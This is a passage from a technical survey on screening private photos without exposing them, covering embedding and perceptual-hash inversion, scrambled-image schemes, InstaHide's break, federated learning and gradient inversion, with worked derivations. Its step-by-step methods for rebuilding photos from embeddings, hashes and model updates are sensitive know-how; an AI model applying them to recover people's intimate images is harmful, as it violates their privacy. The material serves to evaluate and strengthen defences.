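Encoders differ most in how much their vectors reveal about identity. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) ran four inversion attacks on single vectors and used face-recognition software to check whether each rebuilt face matched the right person. With vectors from a face recogniser, between 67% and 100% of the rebuilt faces matched, depending on the attack. With CLIP, DINOv2 and two other general encoders, the rate was at or near zero. The researchers work for Persona,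 an identity-verification company with an interest in using such encoders, but they say that failed inversions don't prove privacy.

Recognising a face is also easier than rebuilding one. In the same study, on one celebrity dataset, a simple matching program used CLIP vectors to link 16% to 20% of same-person pairs when set to wrongly match about one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. So an attacker who already has a picture of somebody has a fair chance of finding that person in a set of stolen vectors. George and colleagues propose removing the directions in the embedding that best separate people. This worked well for most encoders, but on that dataset 10% to 15% of the pairs could still be linked from their CLIP vectors.

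Face recognisers are the worst case, and disguising the photo before the recogniser processes it doesn't seem to help. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) trained a small network to convert stolen face embeddings into the kind that a public face generator takes as input. Other recognisers, set to let through 1% of strangers, accepted the generated faces 77% to 84% of the time. The same attack on four "privacy-preserving" recognisers, which hide visual information in the input photo, succeeded 68% to 84% of the time.

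These results suggest that the Brazilian police could share the room model's typical embeddings more safely than the ensemble's vectors. Each typical embedding averages five pictures, so a decoder would presumably produce a generic bedroom. The ensemble's age model tended to group pictures of the same person, which suggests that its 4,096 numbers behave more like a face recogniser's than like CLIP's. An inversion test on lawful photos would show whether they do.

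### Defences, and attackers who know about them

Adding random noise to the embeddings is a poor defence against reconstruction. Athanasiou and colleagues found that a modest amount lowered accuracy by about one point but didn't make the reconstructions any worse. Adding enough noise to spoil the reconstructions reduced accuracy to 17%.

Their alternative, TrustCLIP, is a small network that alters the features before anyone else receives them. Its training rewards accurate classification and penalises good reconstructions by a simulated attacker:

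$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term is the classification loss, the second is the attacker's reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to privacy. In the best setting, accuracy stayed just below 83%, while the DreamSim difference rose from 0.215 to 0.80. An attacker retrained on the altered features did only slightly better than the original one. In a vision-language model, however, the version that kept most of the accuracy raised the difference only from 0.32 to 0.39.

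TrustCLIP is a promising defence, but it has two limits. It deliberately preserves the general content of a scene, and in an intimate photo that content may be what needs to stay private. The evidence for its privacy also depends on the attacks that the researchers tried. They cite a theorem that no decoder can recover more information than the altered features contain, but the theorem puts no limit on how much information those features contain.

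Lei and colleagues show that testing a defence against an uninformed attacker can be misleading. They attacked CLIP features protected by DISCO, which removes some of the features' channels. On a scale where 1 means an identical picture, their reconstructions scored 0.67 without the defence and 0.08 with it. When they had the attack ignore channels with unusually small values, which were mostly the removed ones, the score against the same defence rose to 0.46.

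### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a much shorter summary. It is a fingerprint designed to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so that a platform can recognise copies of known images. Apple's NeuralHash, which the company announced in 2021 for detecting CSAM and later abandoned, shows how close a hash can be to an embedding. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted it from a Mac. A neural network condenses the picture into 128 numbers, $z$. The software then compares $z$ with 96 fixed dividing planes and records which side of each it falls on:

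$$h_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b_i \cdot z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $b_i$ describes the $i$-th plane. The result is 96 bits, or 12 bytes.

Struppek and colleagues tested what these bits reveal by training a small network to guess the subject of a photo from its hash alone. With 1,000 possible subjects, it was right 4.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. It did far better on a few subjects, recognising 52% of the pictures of websites. The experiment also shows that a screening model could learn very little from hashes. Training on them would sacrifice nearly all the accuracy and still leak some information, especially about an owner who uploads thousands of hashes.

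Longer hashes probably leak more. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used system, produces 144-byte hashes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) recounts that Microsoft called these hashes irreversible until a blog post suggested they might contain enough information to synthesise images. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) then trained an image generator on the hashes of 1,000 celebrity portraits, using a graphics card from 2015. Given a new hash from PhotoDNA, NeuralHash or PDQ, the generator produced a face that often had roughly the right shape and hair.

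Take It Down, a service where people can report intimate pictures taken of them before they turned 18, uses the PDQ hash. The picture stays on the person's device and only the hash goes to the service, which tells users that nobody can recreate the picture from it. Hawkes and colleagues recommend treating such hashes almost as carefully as the pictures. Their reconstructions alone don't quite justify this caution, because a generator trained only on portraits will produce a portrait from any input. But even without reconstructing the photo, anyone who has both the hash and a copy of the photo can confirm that they match, and so learn that somebody reported it.

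### Blurred and masked faces

Blurring faces removes the part of a photo that most obviously identifies someone and keeps the rest. It has little effect on general object recognition. Yang, Yau and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet for *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), and networks trained on the result lost at most one percentage point of accuracy. A detector for documents or nudity could probably learn about as well from photos with blurred faces, but an age estimator, which a CSAM detector needs, could not. Masking whole private objects, as in VizWiz-Priv, is even worse for training.

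A solid mask destroys the pixels under it, but a blur only mixes them, and a network can learn to recognize what was blurred. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) demonstrated this by training networks to match blurred and pixelated faces to names. The attacker needs to know the blurring method and have pictures of the people who might be in the photo, both of which are easy to get for a public dataset.

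Even a perfect mask covers only the face. In the photo of the woman in the mirror, her body, her tattoos and the bedroom would remain visible, and people who know her might recognize her from these. Software can also match photos by their surroundings. When George and colleagues gave general encoders enough of the background, the encoders rated a different person in the same place as a closer match than the same person elsewhere. An attacker could use this to link a masked photo to an unmasked one from the same room.

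### Scrambled images that a network can still read

Another family of methods scrambles the whole picture with a secret key, in a way that a suitable network can still use. These methods often go by the name of learnable encryption. Nagamori and Kiya (2023), in *Combined Use of Federated Learning and Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification*, describe one for vision transformers, which suit it because they process a picture in blocks anyway:

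1. The user's software cuts the photo into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffles them into a secret order.
2. It writes each block as a list of 768 numbers, $x$, and multiplies the list by the inverse of a secret matrix $A$.
3. It changes the model to match, by multiplying the model's first matrix, $E$, by $A$, and by putting the model's information about block positions into the same secret order.

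The two changes cancel out when the model processes the photo:

$$(x A^{-1})(A E) = x E$$

The rest of the network therefore receives the same numbers in a different order, which makes no difference to a transformer. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the scrambled system scored 97.7% and an ordinary one 97.8%.

This scheme protects the photos that a model screens. The model is trained with ordinary federated learning on unscrambled photos. Related schemes also scramble the training photos.

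Nagamori and Kiya did not test any attack, but the equation that preserves the accuracy suggests one. Whoever runs the model computes $xE$ for every block $x$. If they also have the original $E$, and it is an invertible 768 by 768 matrix (768 is the usual width for a medium-sized vision transformer), they can multiply by its inverse to recover the block exactly. They can then work out the order of the blocks by comparing the shuffled position information with the original. In this scheme, a server combines the participants' models before each user scrambles a copy, so the server has $E$. Hiding the photos from it would require a different company to run the scrambled model, and even that company could start an attack from the public weights the participants began training with.

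Other methods rotate and flip each block, invert its brightness, swap its colour channels and shuffle the blocks. Each block still contains a legible fragment of the photo, and software can partly reassemble the fragments. When Lei and colleagues shuffled CLIP's patch vectors as a defence, a small classifier returned 21% of them to their exact positions and most of the others close to theirs. Some of the rebuilt pictures still showed the main features of the originals.

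Scrambling the pictures doesn't hide their labels either. *PPIDSG* (Ma, Yao and Xu, 2023) simulated federated learning on block-scrambled images with an honest-but-curious server, which follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. From the model updates, the server inferred 86% to 100% of the labels, depending on the network and dataset. If the labels mark nudity, the server can learn which photos contain it without unscrambling them.

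### InstaHide

InstaHide was the best-known attempt to make training photos unreadable while leaving them useful. Huang, Song, Li and Arora published it in 2020. To encode one private photo, the software mixes it with several others, typically another private photo and a few from a public collection, and then flips the sign of random pixels:

$$\tilde{x} = s \odot (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k)$$

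The weights $\lambda$ are random and add up to 1, and $s$ is a list containing a random +1 or −1 for each pixel value. The software mixes the private photos' labels in the same proportions and makes a new mixture for each round of training. The result looks like coloured static to a person, but a network trained on it loses only a little accuracy. The designers argued that an attacker would have to try an impractical number of combinations to find out which photos were in a mixture.

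They also published a challenge, with 5,000 encodings made from 100 private photos. Carlini, Deng and colleagues solved it within months without doing that search, using a method described in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). First they took the absolute value of every pixel, which removed the sign flips but also lost each pixel's original sign. Next they trained a network to judge whether two encodings contained the same private photo, and used its answers to group the encodings. Each private photo had gone into about 100 encodings, mixed with different images each time. Finally, they searched for the set of 100 photos that best fit all the encodings together, treating the public pictures as noise, and recovered recognisable versions of the private photos. Mixing each photo afresh helps a model learn from the encodings, but it also gave the attackers many independent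 views of each photo.

A better way of mixing might have stopped this attack, but Carlini and colleagues also proved that no encoding of this general kind can satisfy a strict definition of privacy, under which an attacker can't tell which of two datasets someone encoded. The proof uses the fact that if the encoded photos are good enough to train a working model, the attacker can train one and see what it has learned. Weaker kinds of privacy remain possible, such as making it hard to rebuild any one photo. A designer who claims one must state exactly what the encoding hides and from whom, and either prove it or let people who know the whole method try to break it.

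The impossibility proof doesn't apply to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, because the trained model is encrypted too. Whoever trained the model can't use it to learn anything without the key.

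## Training on the phone: personal and federated models

A developer can also leave the photos on people's phones and train the model there in one of two ways. With a personal model, each phone adapts a model to its owner's photos, and the result stays on the phone. With federated learning, many phones compute changes to one shared model and send those changes to a server, which combines them.

### A model for one owner

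The classifier that Serra and colleagues fitted to new users from 16 private and 16 public photos shows how little work a phone has to do. The phone runs a ready-made network $f$ on the 32 photos. Like the Brazilian room model, it averages the embeddings in each group, which gives $c_{\text{priv}}$ for the private photos and $c_{\text{pub}}$ for the public ones. To screen a new photo $x$, it gives three lists to a small decision network $g$:

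$$\hat p = g\big(f(x),\, c_{\text{priv}},\, c_{\text{pub}}\big)$$

The developer has already trained $f$ and $g$ on many imaginary users, so $g$ can compare a photo with any pair of averages it receives. Fitting the model to a new owner changes no weights, and Serra and colleagues say an ordinary user's machine can do it. The method also worked for kinds of private content not used in the earlier training, with F1 scores between 82% and 85%.

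The two averages are the only personal data in this model. As long as they stay on the phone, the developer learns nothing from the owner's photos, and anyone who can break in to read the averages can probably open the photos too. When the owner deletes a photo, the phone removes its influence by recomputing the average without it. The averages are most likely to leak through a backup, because an app that copies its data to a cloud account would copy them as well.

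However, the owner has to label the photos. *Predicting Event Memorability Using Personalized Federated Learning* (Banerjee, 2025) describes this problem for people who wear cameras that record their days. A purely personal model kept their pictures private, but each wearer had to rate many images before it worked well. Labelling 32 photos is much less work, though people may dislike picking out their 16 most private pictures for an app.

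A personal model also needs a general model to start from, which Serra and colleagues trained on Flickr photos. Training on one phone does not improve the models on other phones, so if the starting model fails to recognise a new design of identity card, every owner has to train their own copy to recognise it. Federated learning is designed to combine what the models learn on separate phones.

### One round of federated averaging

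McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google for data such as photos and typed messages, which are useful for training but too sensitive to collect. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. The server picks a random set $S$ of the available phones and sends them the current weights, $w_t$.
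2. Each phone $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ photos and arrives at its own weights, $w^k_{t+1}$.
3. The phone sends the server its model update, $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$.
4. The server averages the updates, counting each phone in proportion to its number of photos, and adds the result to the shared model.

With $n$ as the total number of photos on the phones in that round, the last step is

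$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Suppose one weight stands at 0.50 and two phones take part. A phone with 30 photos proposes raising the weight by 0.08, and a phone with 10 photos proposes lowering it by 0.04. The weighted average is

$$\tfrac{30}{40}(0.08) + \tfrac{10}{40}(-0.04) = 0.06 - 0.01 = 0.05$$

so the weight becomes 0.55. The server does the same for every weight in the model, of which there may be millions, and then starts the next round.

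In step 2, McMahan and colleagues had each phone take many small training steps before sending its update, instead of computing and sending a single gradient. With batches of 10 photos and five passes through its album, the phone with 30 photos would take 15 steps. The extra steps reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters because phones have slow uplinks and can join only a few rounds a day. Averaging works because all the phones in a round start from the same weights. When the researchers averaged two networks that had started from the same weights, the result was better than either network, but it was bad when the two had started from different random weights.

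McMahan and colleagues note that an update can't contain more information than the data behind it. That is a weak guarantee if the data are intimate. Attackers can sometimes rebuild photos from updates, so companies that deploy federated learning usually add encryption and random noise.

### Labels that nobody else can supply

McMahan and colleagues say that an ideal problem for federated learning has three properties: real data from phones are better for training than the available substitutes, the data are sensitive or bulky, and labels arise naturally as people use their phones. Photo screening has the first two. McMahan and colleagues say the photos on people's phones are probably quite unlike those on Flickr.

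Labels are much harder to get. A keyboard app gets them automatically, because the next word someone types is the label for its prediction. For photos, McMahan and colleagues suggest recording which ones the owner deletes, shares or views. This suits their own example, predicting which photos someone will want to look at again, but these actions are a less reliable sign of whether a photo is private. People send intimate photos to their partners and leave thousands of others unshared because they are dull, so a model trained to predict sharing would learn a good deal about photo quality rather than privacy.

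Corrections from the owner are more direct. The owner could tap a button after a warning to say that the photo isn't private, or move a private photo the model missed into a hidden album. But people notice false warnings, which interrupt them, far more readily than missed photos, so a model that learned mainly from corrections would tend to warn less and less. Hidden albums provide deliberate labels for private photos, but only from people who use them.

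The phone could also have a large vision-language model label photos, perhaps overnight, and train a small screening model to imitate it. No person sees the photos, but the small model learns the large one's definition of private, which may not suit a camera roll if it comes from public datasets. *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities* (2025) compares the instructions that annotators received for several such datasets. One set defined private photos as those to do with the private sphere, such as self-portraits, family, friends and home. That definition may pick out a minority of pictures on Flickr, but it would cover most of those on a phone, and a warning that appears on most photos is useless.

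The developer can't check the labels, whichever source they come from. For a public dataset, several annotators can judge the same photo and a researcher can examine their disagreements. On a phone, one person labels the photo, perhaps carelessly, and the developer sees neither the photo nor the label. The phones can measure how often the model agrees with their labels and report only that figure, but it will look good even if the labels are consistently wrong.

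These methods don't help much with CSAM. The phones that hold it belong largely to offenders and to the children in the pictures, and a company can't reasonably ask either group to label images. Federated learning could be more useful among police forces and hotlines, since it can also connect a few institutions instead of millions of phones. They could in principle train a joint detector without exchanging images, provided the law allowed them to share the model updates.

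### Uneven albums and rare photos

Albums differ in size and content from one phone to the next. The best public evidence on how this affects training comes from *FLAIR* (Song, Granqvist and Talwar, 2022), an Apple benchmark of 429,078 Flickr photos grouped by the 51,414 people who posted them. Most of these people have one to ten photos in the collection, but the most active 2.3% have as many as everyone else combined. Under plain federated averaging, that 2.3% would have about half the influence on the model.

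Annotators labelled the main objects in each photo using 17 broad classes, such as food or music, and 1,628 narrow ones. Song and colleagues trained the same medium-sized network in three ways. Central training put all the photos on one machine. Federated training simulated 5,000 rounds with 200 users in each. Private federated training also limited each user's update and added noise, so the finished model would depend very little on any one person. The scores below are average precision, which is 100 if the model ranks every photo that contains a class above every photo that doesn't. The per-class score counts all classes equally, whereas common classes dominate the overall score.

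| Classes | Starting weights | Score | Central | Federated | Private federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 broad | Random | Per class | 60.4 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| 17 broad | Random | Overall | 87.6 | 82.9 | 63.2 |
| 17 broad | Pretrained on ImageNet | Per class | 67.7 | 62.1 | 44.3 |
| 17 broad | Pretrained on ImageNet | Overall | 90.4 | 88.8 | 80.2 |
| 1,628 narrow | Random | Per class | 14.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
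| 1,628 narrow | Random | Overall | 43.2 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| 1,628 narrow | Pretrained on ImageNet | Per class | 20.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,628 narrow | Pretrained on ImageNet | Overall | 48.0 | 27.3 | 12.7 |

With a pretrained network and broad classes, keeping the photos on the phones lowers the overall score by less than two points, but with narrow classes the per-class score falls by 90%, even before noise is added.

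Rarity explains most of this. With a pretrained network, the score for food fell from 96.6 in central training to 95.7 in federated training and 89.8 in private federated training. The score for games, one of the rarest broad classes, fell from 42.4 to 17.0 and then to 0.2. More than three quarters of the narrow classes appear in the photos of fewer than one user in a thousand. With 200 users per round, such a class appears in at most about one round in five, usually on only one phone. The server then averages that phone's update with 199 others from phones that have no photos of that class.

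A screening model may have the same problem. Passports, prescriptions and pictures of injuries are probably rare on any one phone, and some kinds of sensitive photo are absent from most phones. A model that only classifies photos as private or not has more examples to learn from, so it should lose less than FLAIR's narrow classes did. But its average score could be high even if it missed the unusual photos that would do the most harm if exposed.

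FLAIR, the main photo benchmark for private training, can't show how large the loss would be, because Song and colleagues selected photos that weren't private. Software removed every photo in which it detected a face, and then two people checked each remaining photo for personal information. The photos were also already public, and strangers labelled them.

Later experiments produced much higher private scores. Granqvist, Song and colleagues (2024), in *pfl-research*, a set of simulation tools from Apple, returned to the 17 broad classes. They scored about 62 per class without noise, as in 2022. With noise, most methods scored between 61.5 and 61.6, compared with 44.3 in the original private run. Private scores depend heavily on settings such as how many phones join each round, so the two results may not describe equally strong protection, but the 18-point loss in the original paper is clearly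 not fixed.

In the same experiments, Granqvist and colleagues shuffled the photos among simulated users so that everyone had the same number and a similar mixture. The score with noise rose from 61.5 to 65.2, which suggests that differences in what people photograph, and how much, lower the score by roughly four points.

Another difficulty, which simulations generally leave out, is that phones aren't always available. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part in training only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. FLAIR's network has over 11 million weights, or about 45 megabytes at the usual precision, which would take about 45 seconds to upload at a megabyte a second. That is fine overnight on home wi-fi but unwelcome on a prepaid mobile plan. Availability also varies with who owns the phone. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British English speakers, whose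 phones are plugged in at different times. A screening model might likewise learn less from people who have old phones or no wi-fi at home, and so work less well for them.

Most published experiments are too small to show such effects. Granqvist and colleagues reviewed recent papers at three leading machine-learning conferences and found 162 with federated simulations. Only six included more than 1,000 clients, and 142 gave results for 100 or fewer.

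### A federated privacy adviser

*Personalized Image Privacy Advisors via Federated Daisy-Chaining*, a paper by Banerjee, Subramaniam and colleagues for the computer-vision conference WACV 2026, comes closest to a federated version of the advisers described earlier. Its model predicts how risky a particular person would consider a photo, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. A frozen copy of CLIP turns the photo and the objects in it into embeddings, and a small network combines these with some information about the person. Only the small network is trained. It has about a fourteenth as many trainable weights as the centrally trained models in the paper's comparison, so phones would have much less to send.

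The data come from DIPA2, the set of photos in which annotators rated each listed object. The experiment treats each of the 442 annotators as a phone owner. According to the paper's supplement, Banerjee (2026), 114 of them supplied half the ratings, and the method handles these "data-rich" people differently from the other 328:

1. Each data-rich person's device trains the model on that person's ratings and sends it to the server.
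2. The server sorts these models into two clusters by comparing their last layers, on the theory that people with similar attitudes end up with similar weights.
3. The device of someone with few ratings tries out each cluster's model on a few of its owner's ratings and picks the cluster that fits best.
4. It then receives the model of one randomly chosen data-rich person in that cluster and trains it further on its owner's few ratings. This passing of a model from person to person is the daisy-chaining of the title.
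5. The server averages the models within each cluster, and then averages the clusters into a global model.

The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and real ratings. FedProx is a variant of federated averaging that penalizes large differences between each phone's model and the shared model. FedMEM, the method from the work on wearable cameras, uses clusters without daisy-chaining, and FedDC does the reverse.

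| Method | People with many ratings | People with few ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Each person alone | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Federated averaging | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| FedProx | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| FedMEM | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| FedDC | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| The new method | 0.88 | 0.59 |

Pooling helps most for people who have labelled few photos, which on real phones would be nearly everyone. Plain federated averaging cut the error for people with few labels by about a fifth, and the new method cut it by more than two fifths. This is decent evidence that one person's judgements about privacy can improve predictions for another.

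The case for the new method itself is weaker. Banerjee and colleagues say it outperforms existing central and federated advisers, but the older FedDC did better for people with many ratings and almost as well for the rest. Banerjee reports that the difference from FedDC is statistically significant in each of five runs. However, the test compares scores from 30 successive rounds of training, which are not independent because each round builds on the one before. The ranking also seems to depend on the set-up. Banerjee (2024) put an earlier version of the adviser 36% ahead of FedDC in a thesis presentation, *Advancing Federated Learning*.

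To get these results, the method also gives up some privacy compared with plain federated averaging, even though every photo stays on its owner's phone. In plain federated averaging, participants receive only a blend of many people's updates. Here, someone with few ratings receives a copy of one stranger's model, just trained on that stranger's photos and ratings. The server also needs access to individual models to cluster them, so the method couldn't simply use secure aggregation, which reveals only their sum.

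Like most such work, Banerjee's experiment did not use phones. The whole simulation ran on one graphics card, with photos the annotators had not taken and ratings they had already supplied. The experiment therefore tests whether pooling judgements helps, but does not show how to get those judgements from people about their own albums.

### What deployment takes

No photo-screening model in use today is publicly known to have been trained by federated learning. Companies rarely explain how they train these models, so some may have been trained this way.

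In *Secure Visual Data Processing via Federated Learning*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect faces and number plates so that a program could blur them. They divided 14,485 public, already labelled training images among simulated participants, and report slightly lower accuracy than with central training. This was a favourable case because faces and number plates are common and easy to label.

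The other example concerns child safety, but in text chats. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) describes a system in which phones would train a grooming detector on their owners' messages. Grooming is rare, and made up only 9% of the training examples even in the research dataset, so the server also sends the phones some "warm-up" data to train on alongside their own. A photo-screening developer could similarly send each phone the embeddings of lawful, licensed examples of rare content. To reduce false alarms, the detector warns someone only after it has flagged several stretches of conversation in a row, a check that isn't possible when screening a single photo.

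*Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on federated learning in a real product. The paper comes from Apple and concerns its virtual assistant, not photos. When someone asks the assistant to play music without naming an app, a model selects which app to open, or prompts the user if its confidence is low.

Ji and colleagues began with simulations on about 788,000 examples they already held centrally. Ordinary central training reached an accuracy of 85.6%. Simulated private federated training reached 85.2% with 10,000 devices in each of 500 rounds, and 83% with 1,000 devices. When they started from an existing model, retraining only its top layer worked better than retraining all of it. It also makes uploads smaller and reduces the damage from noise.

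Before training on real devices, the researchers used a privacy-protecting method to count how many had at least one usable example. The examples came from users' explicit feedback, which each device stored along with the model's inputs. A small program then trained the model in an isolated part of the device, added noise, and encrypted the result before sending it.

The new model opened the right app in 89.9% of cases, up from 89.2%. In a two-week trial on about 15 million devices, the assistant had to ask the user 15.6% less often, and the rate of completed tasks rose by 0.07%. Ji and colleagues attributed the gain mainly to fresher data, because the old model had learned from older records on Apple's servers and people's habits had since changed.

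So federated learning works at scale, at least for a small model with frequent and fairly clear feedback. The trained part of a photo-screening model could also be small. The model could keep a public encoder fixed and train only a last layer of a few hundred weights, which any phone can do overnight. The feedback would be worse than for music requests, where the user has a definite app in mind and usually has no reason to hide it.

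Apple's preparation would be harder to copy. Apple could choose the number of devices, the learning rates and the number of passes by testing them on centrally held data, and Ji and colleagues warn that simulations mislead unless those data resemble what the devices hold. The developer of a screening model is trying not to collect such data. The settings would have to come from public photos, and the developer would have to find out whether they suit real albums without being able to look at one.

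## What model updates reveal about the photos behind them

In federated learning, a phone keeps its photos but sends the server a model update computed from them. The server can sometimes reconstruct the photos from that update, a process researchers call gradient inversion. It works far better on some networks than on others, and in the easiest case it takes a single division.

### Recovering a photo by division

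Suppose that the first layer of a network is fully connected, which means that each of its neurons reads every pixel. A neuron multiplies the pixel values $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, the bias. If the result $z$ is positive, the neuron passes it on, and the photo has activated the neuron. If $z$ is negative, the neuron passes on zero. This rule is known as ReLU:

$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad a = \max(0, z)$$

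Let $c$ be the rate at which the loss changes as $z$ increases. Its value depends on the rest of the network and on the photo's label. Raising the weight for one pixel changes $z$ in proportion to that pixel's value, and raising the bias changes $z$ by the same amount whatever the photo shows. The two gradients are therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = c$$

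where $\ell$ is the loss. The phone sends both of them. The server divides the first by the second, $c$ cancels out, and the result is the photo $x$. The server doesn't need to know $c$ in advance, as long as it isn't zero.

For example, a photo with three pixels, whose values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, activates a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 2 and a bias of 0.1, because $z$ is 0.4. If $c$ is −0.3, the phone sends a weight gradient of (−0.06, −0.27, −0.15) and a bias gradient of −0.3. Dividing each number in the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the pixel values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. A color photo of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so the server would do 150,528 divisions, which takes a computer less than a second.

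A phone normally combines several photos in one update, and if two of them activate the same neuron, their contributions add up. Say the second photo is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and its $c$ is 0.1. The weight gradients now add up to (0, −0.26, −0.12) and the bias gradients to −0.2. Division gives (0, 1.3, 0.6), which is neither photo. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 1.3 also shows that this can't be a real photo. (The phone would send averages rather than totals, but that halves both gradients and leaves the ratio unchanged.)

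Many earlier attacks of this kind could recover only the photos that had a neuron to themselves. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, got past this limit with an idea from codes that repair lost data:

1. The server does the division for every neuron. This gives it a list of candidates, some of which are real photos and some of which are mixtures.
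2. It runs each candidate through its own copy of the model and tries every possible label. A real photo with the right label reproduces the observed bias gradient exactly, and a mixture doesn't with any label.
3. It computes everything that the confirmed photos contributed to the update and subtracts it.
4. Some neurons that several photos had activated now have only one photo left, so the server starts again from step 1.

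In the three-pixel example, suppose another neuron responds only to the second photo. The server recovers that photo from this neuron and works out that the photo contributed (0.06, 0.01, 0.03) and 0.1 to the shared neuron. Subtracting these from the shared neuron's totals leaves (−0.06, −0.27, −0.15) and −0.3, and the division now gives the first photo.

Step 2 gives the server each photo's label as well as the photo, and the label may record whether the owner considers the photo private.

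Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested this on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. The table shows the average share of photos that an honest-but-curious server recovered exactly.

| Photos per update | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 48.4% |
| 128 | 94.7% | 66.6% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 17.5% | 21.5% | 0.2% |

Recovery breaks down when too few photos activate a neuron that no other photo in the batch activates. In one batch of 256 photos, the attack recovered 17 in its first pass and 18, 13, 10 and 3 in the next four, then stalled at a total of 61.

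The attack finds unusual photos first because they activate neurons that seldom respond to anything else. In the ImageNet test, these photos were visibly darker than the rest. This is a problem for a screening model because a photographed bank statement is mostly white paper and may well stand out from a phone's other pictures in the same way. If it does, sending larger batches would protect the ordinary photos before the bank statement.

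### Searching for a photo that fits

The division doesn't work on most photo networks, because they don't begin with a fully connected layer. Many begin with a convolution, a small filter applied with the same weights at every position in the picture. The gradient for those weights is the sum of the contributions from every position, so dividing it by the bias gradient gives a mixture of thousands of tiny patches, even if the update comes from a single photo. The same happens with a vision transformer, which applies one matrix to all of its patches.

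The other main attack needs no particular kind of layer. The server knows the model's weights, so it can compute the gradient that any picture would produce. It starts with random pixels, compares their gradient with the one that the phone sent, and adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer, typically over some 10,000 rounds. A common form of the objective is

$$\hat x = \arg\min_{x'} \Big[\, 1 - \cos\big(g(x'),\, g^*\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(x') \Big]$$

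Here $g^*$ is the phone's gradient and $g(x')$ is the gradient of the guessed picture $x'$. The first term is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is large for noise and small for smooth pictures, so including it favours guesses that look like photos, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

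Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the attack in 2019, on small and simple networks. They minimised the squared distance between the gradients, as Ren and Zhang (2026) still do in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*. In 2020, Geiping and three colleagues minimised the angle between the gradients instead, added a total variation penalty and reconstructed higher-resolution pictures from ResNets, which are much deeper networks. These results did a lot to spread the view that federated learning doesn't protect photos.

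Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), who included the designers of InstaHide, found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks relied on strong assumptions about the set-up and became much weaker without them. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2026) add that the attacks' objective has hardly changed since 2019. They argue that attacks have improved mainly because researchers made the conditions easier.

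### Modern networks mostly resist the search

Valadi and colleagues tried the attack on networks that a developer might use in practice, assuming an honest-but-curious server. Their test conditions favored the attacker. Except in one check on an older network, each update came from a single photo and a single training step, and the attacker knew the correct label. For the ImageNet classifiers, the researchers picked the most vulnerable of five candidate photos and ran the attack 30 times on each network.

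| Model | Condition | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | One photo | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | Two photos | Almost pure noise |
| SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T | One photo | Traces of the overall colour |
| MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 | One photo | Almost pure noise |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR | One photo, normal training | Noise or a weak overall colour |
| YOLOv8-nano | One photo, inference mode | Faint but visible structure |

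The first five models are classifiers, and the last three are object detectors, which mark where things are in a picture. Either kind could be adapted to detect documents or nudity.

Valadi and colleagues attribute the exception for YOLOv8-nano to normalisation, the rescaling of a network's internal numbers. In normal training, this model computes the scale from the photos it is currently processing, which makes the gradient depend on the photo in a complicated way. In inference mode, which is meant for using a finished model, the scale is fixed and the photo is easier to reconstruct from the gradient. Nobody would normally train YOLOv8-nano in inference mode. The version in the test also had random weights, so the result is weak evidence about a trained one in either mode.

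They also looked at why the search failed on the detectors. They drew a straight path from random noise to the true photo. At points along it, they compared a step towards the photo with the best of ten random steps to see which improved the match more. In normal training, the best random step was better 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the detector, so a search that starts from noise has almost nothing to guide it. With YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, the best random step was never better.

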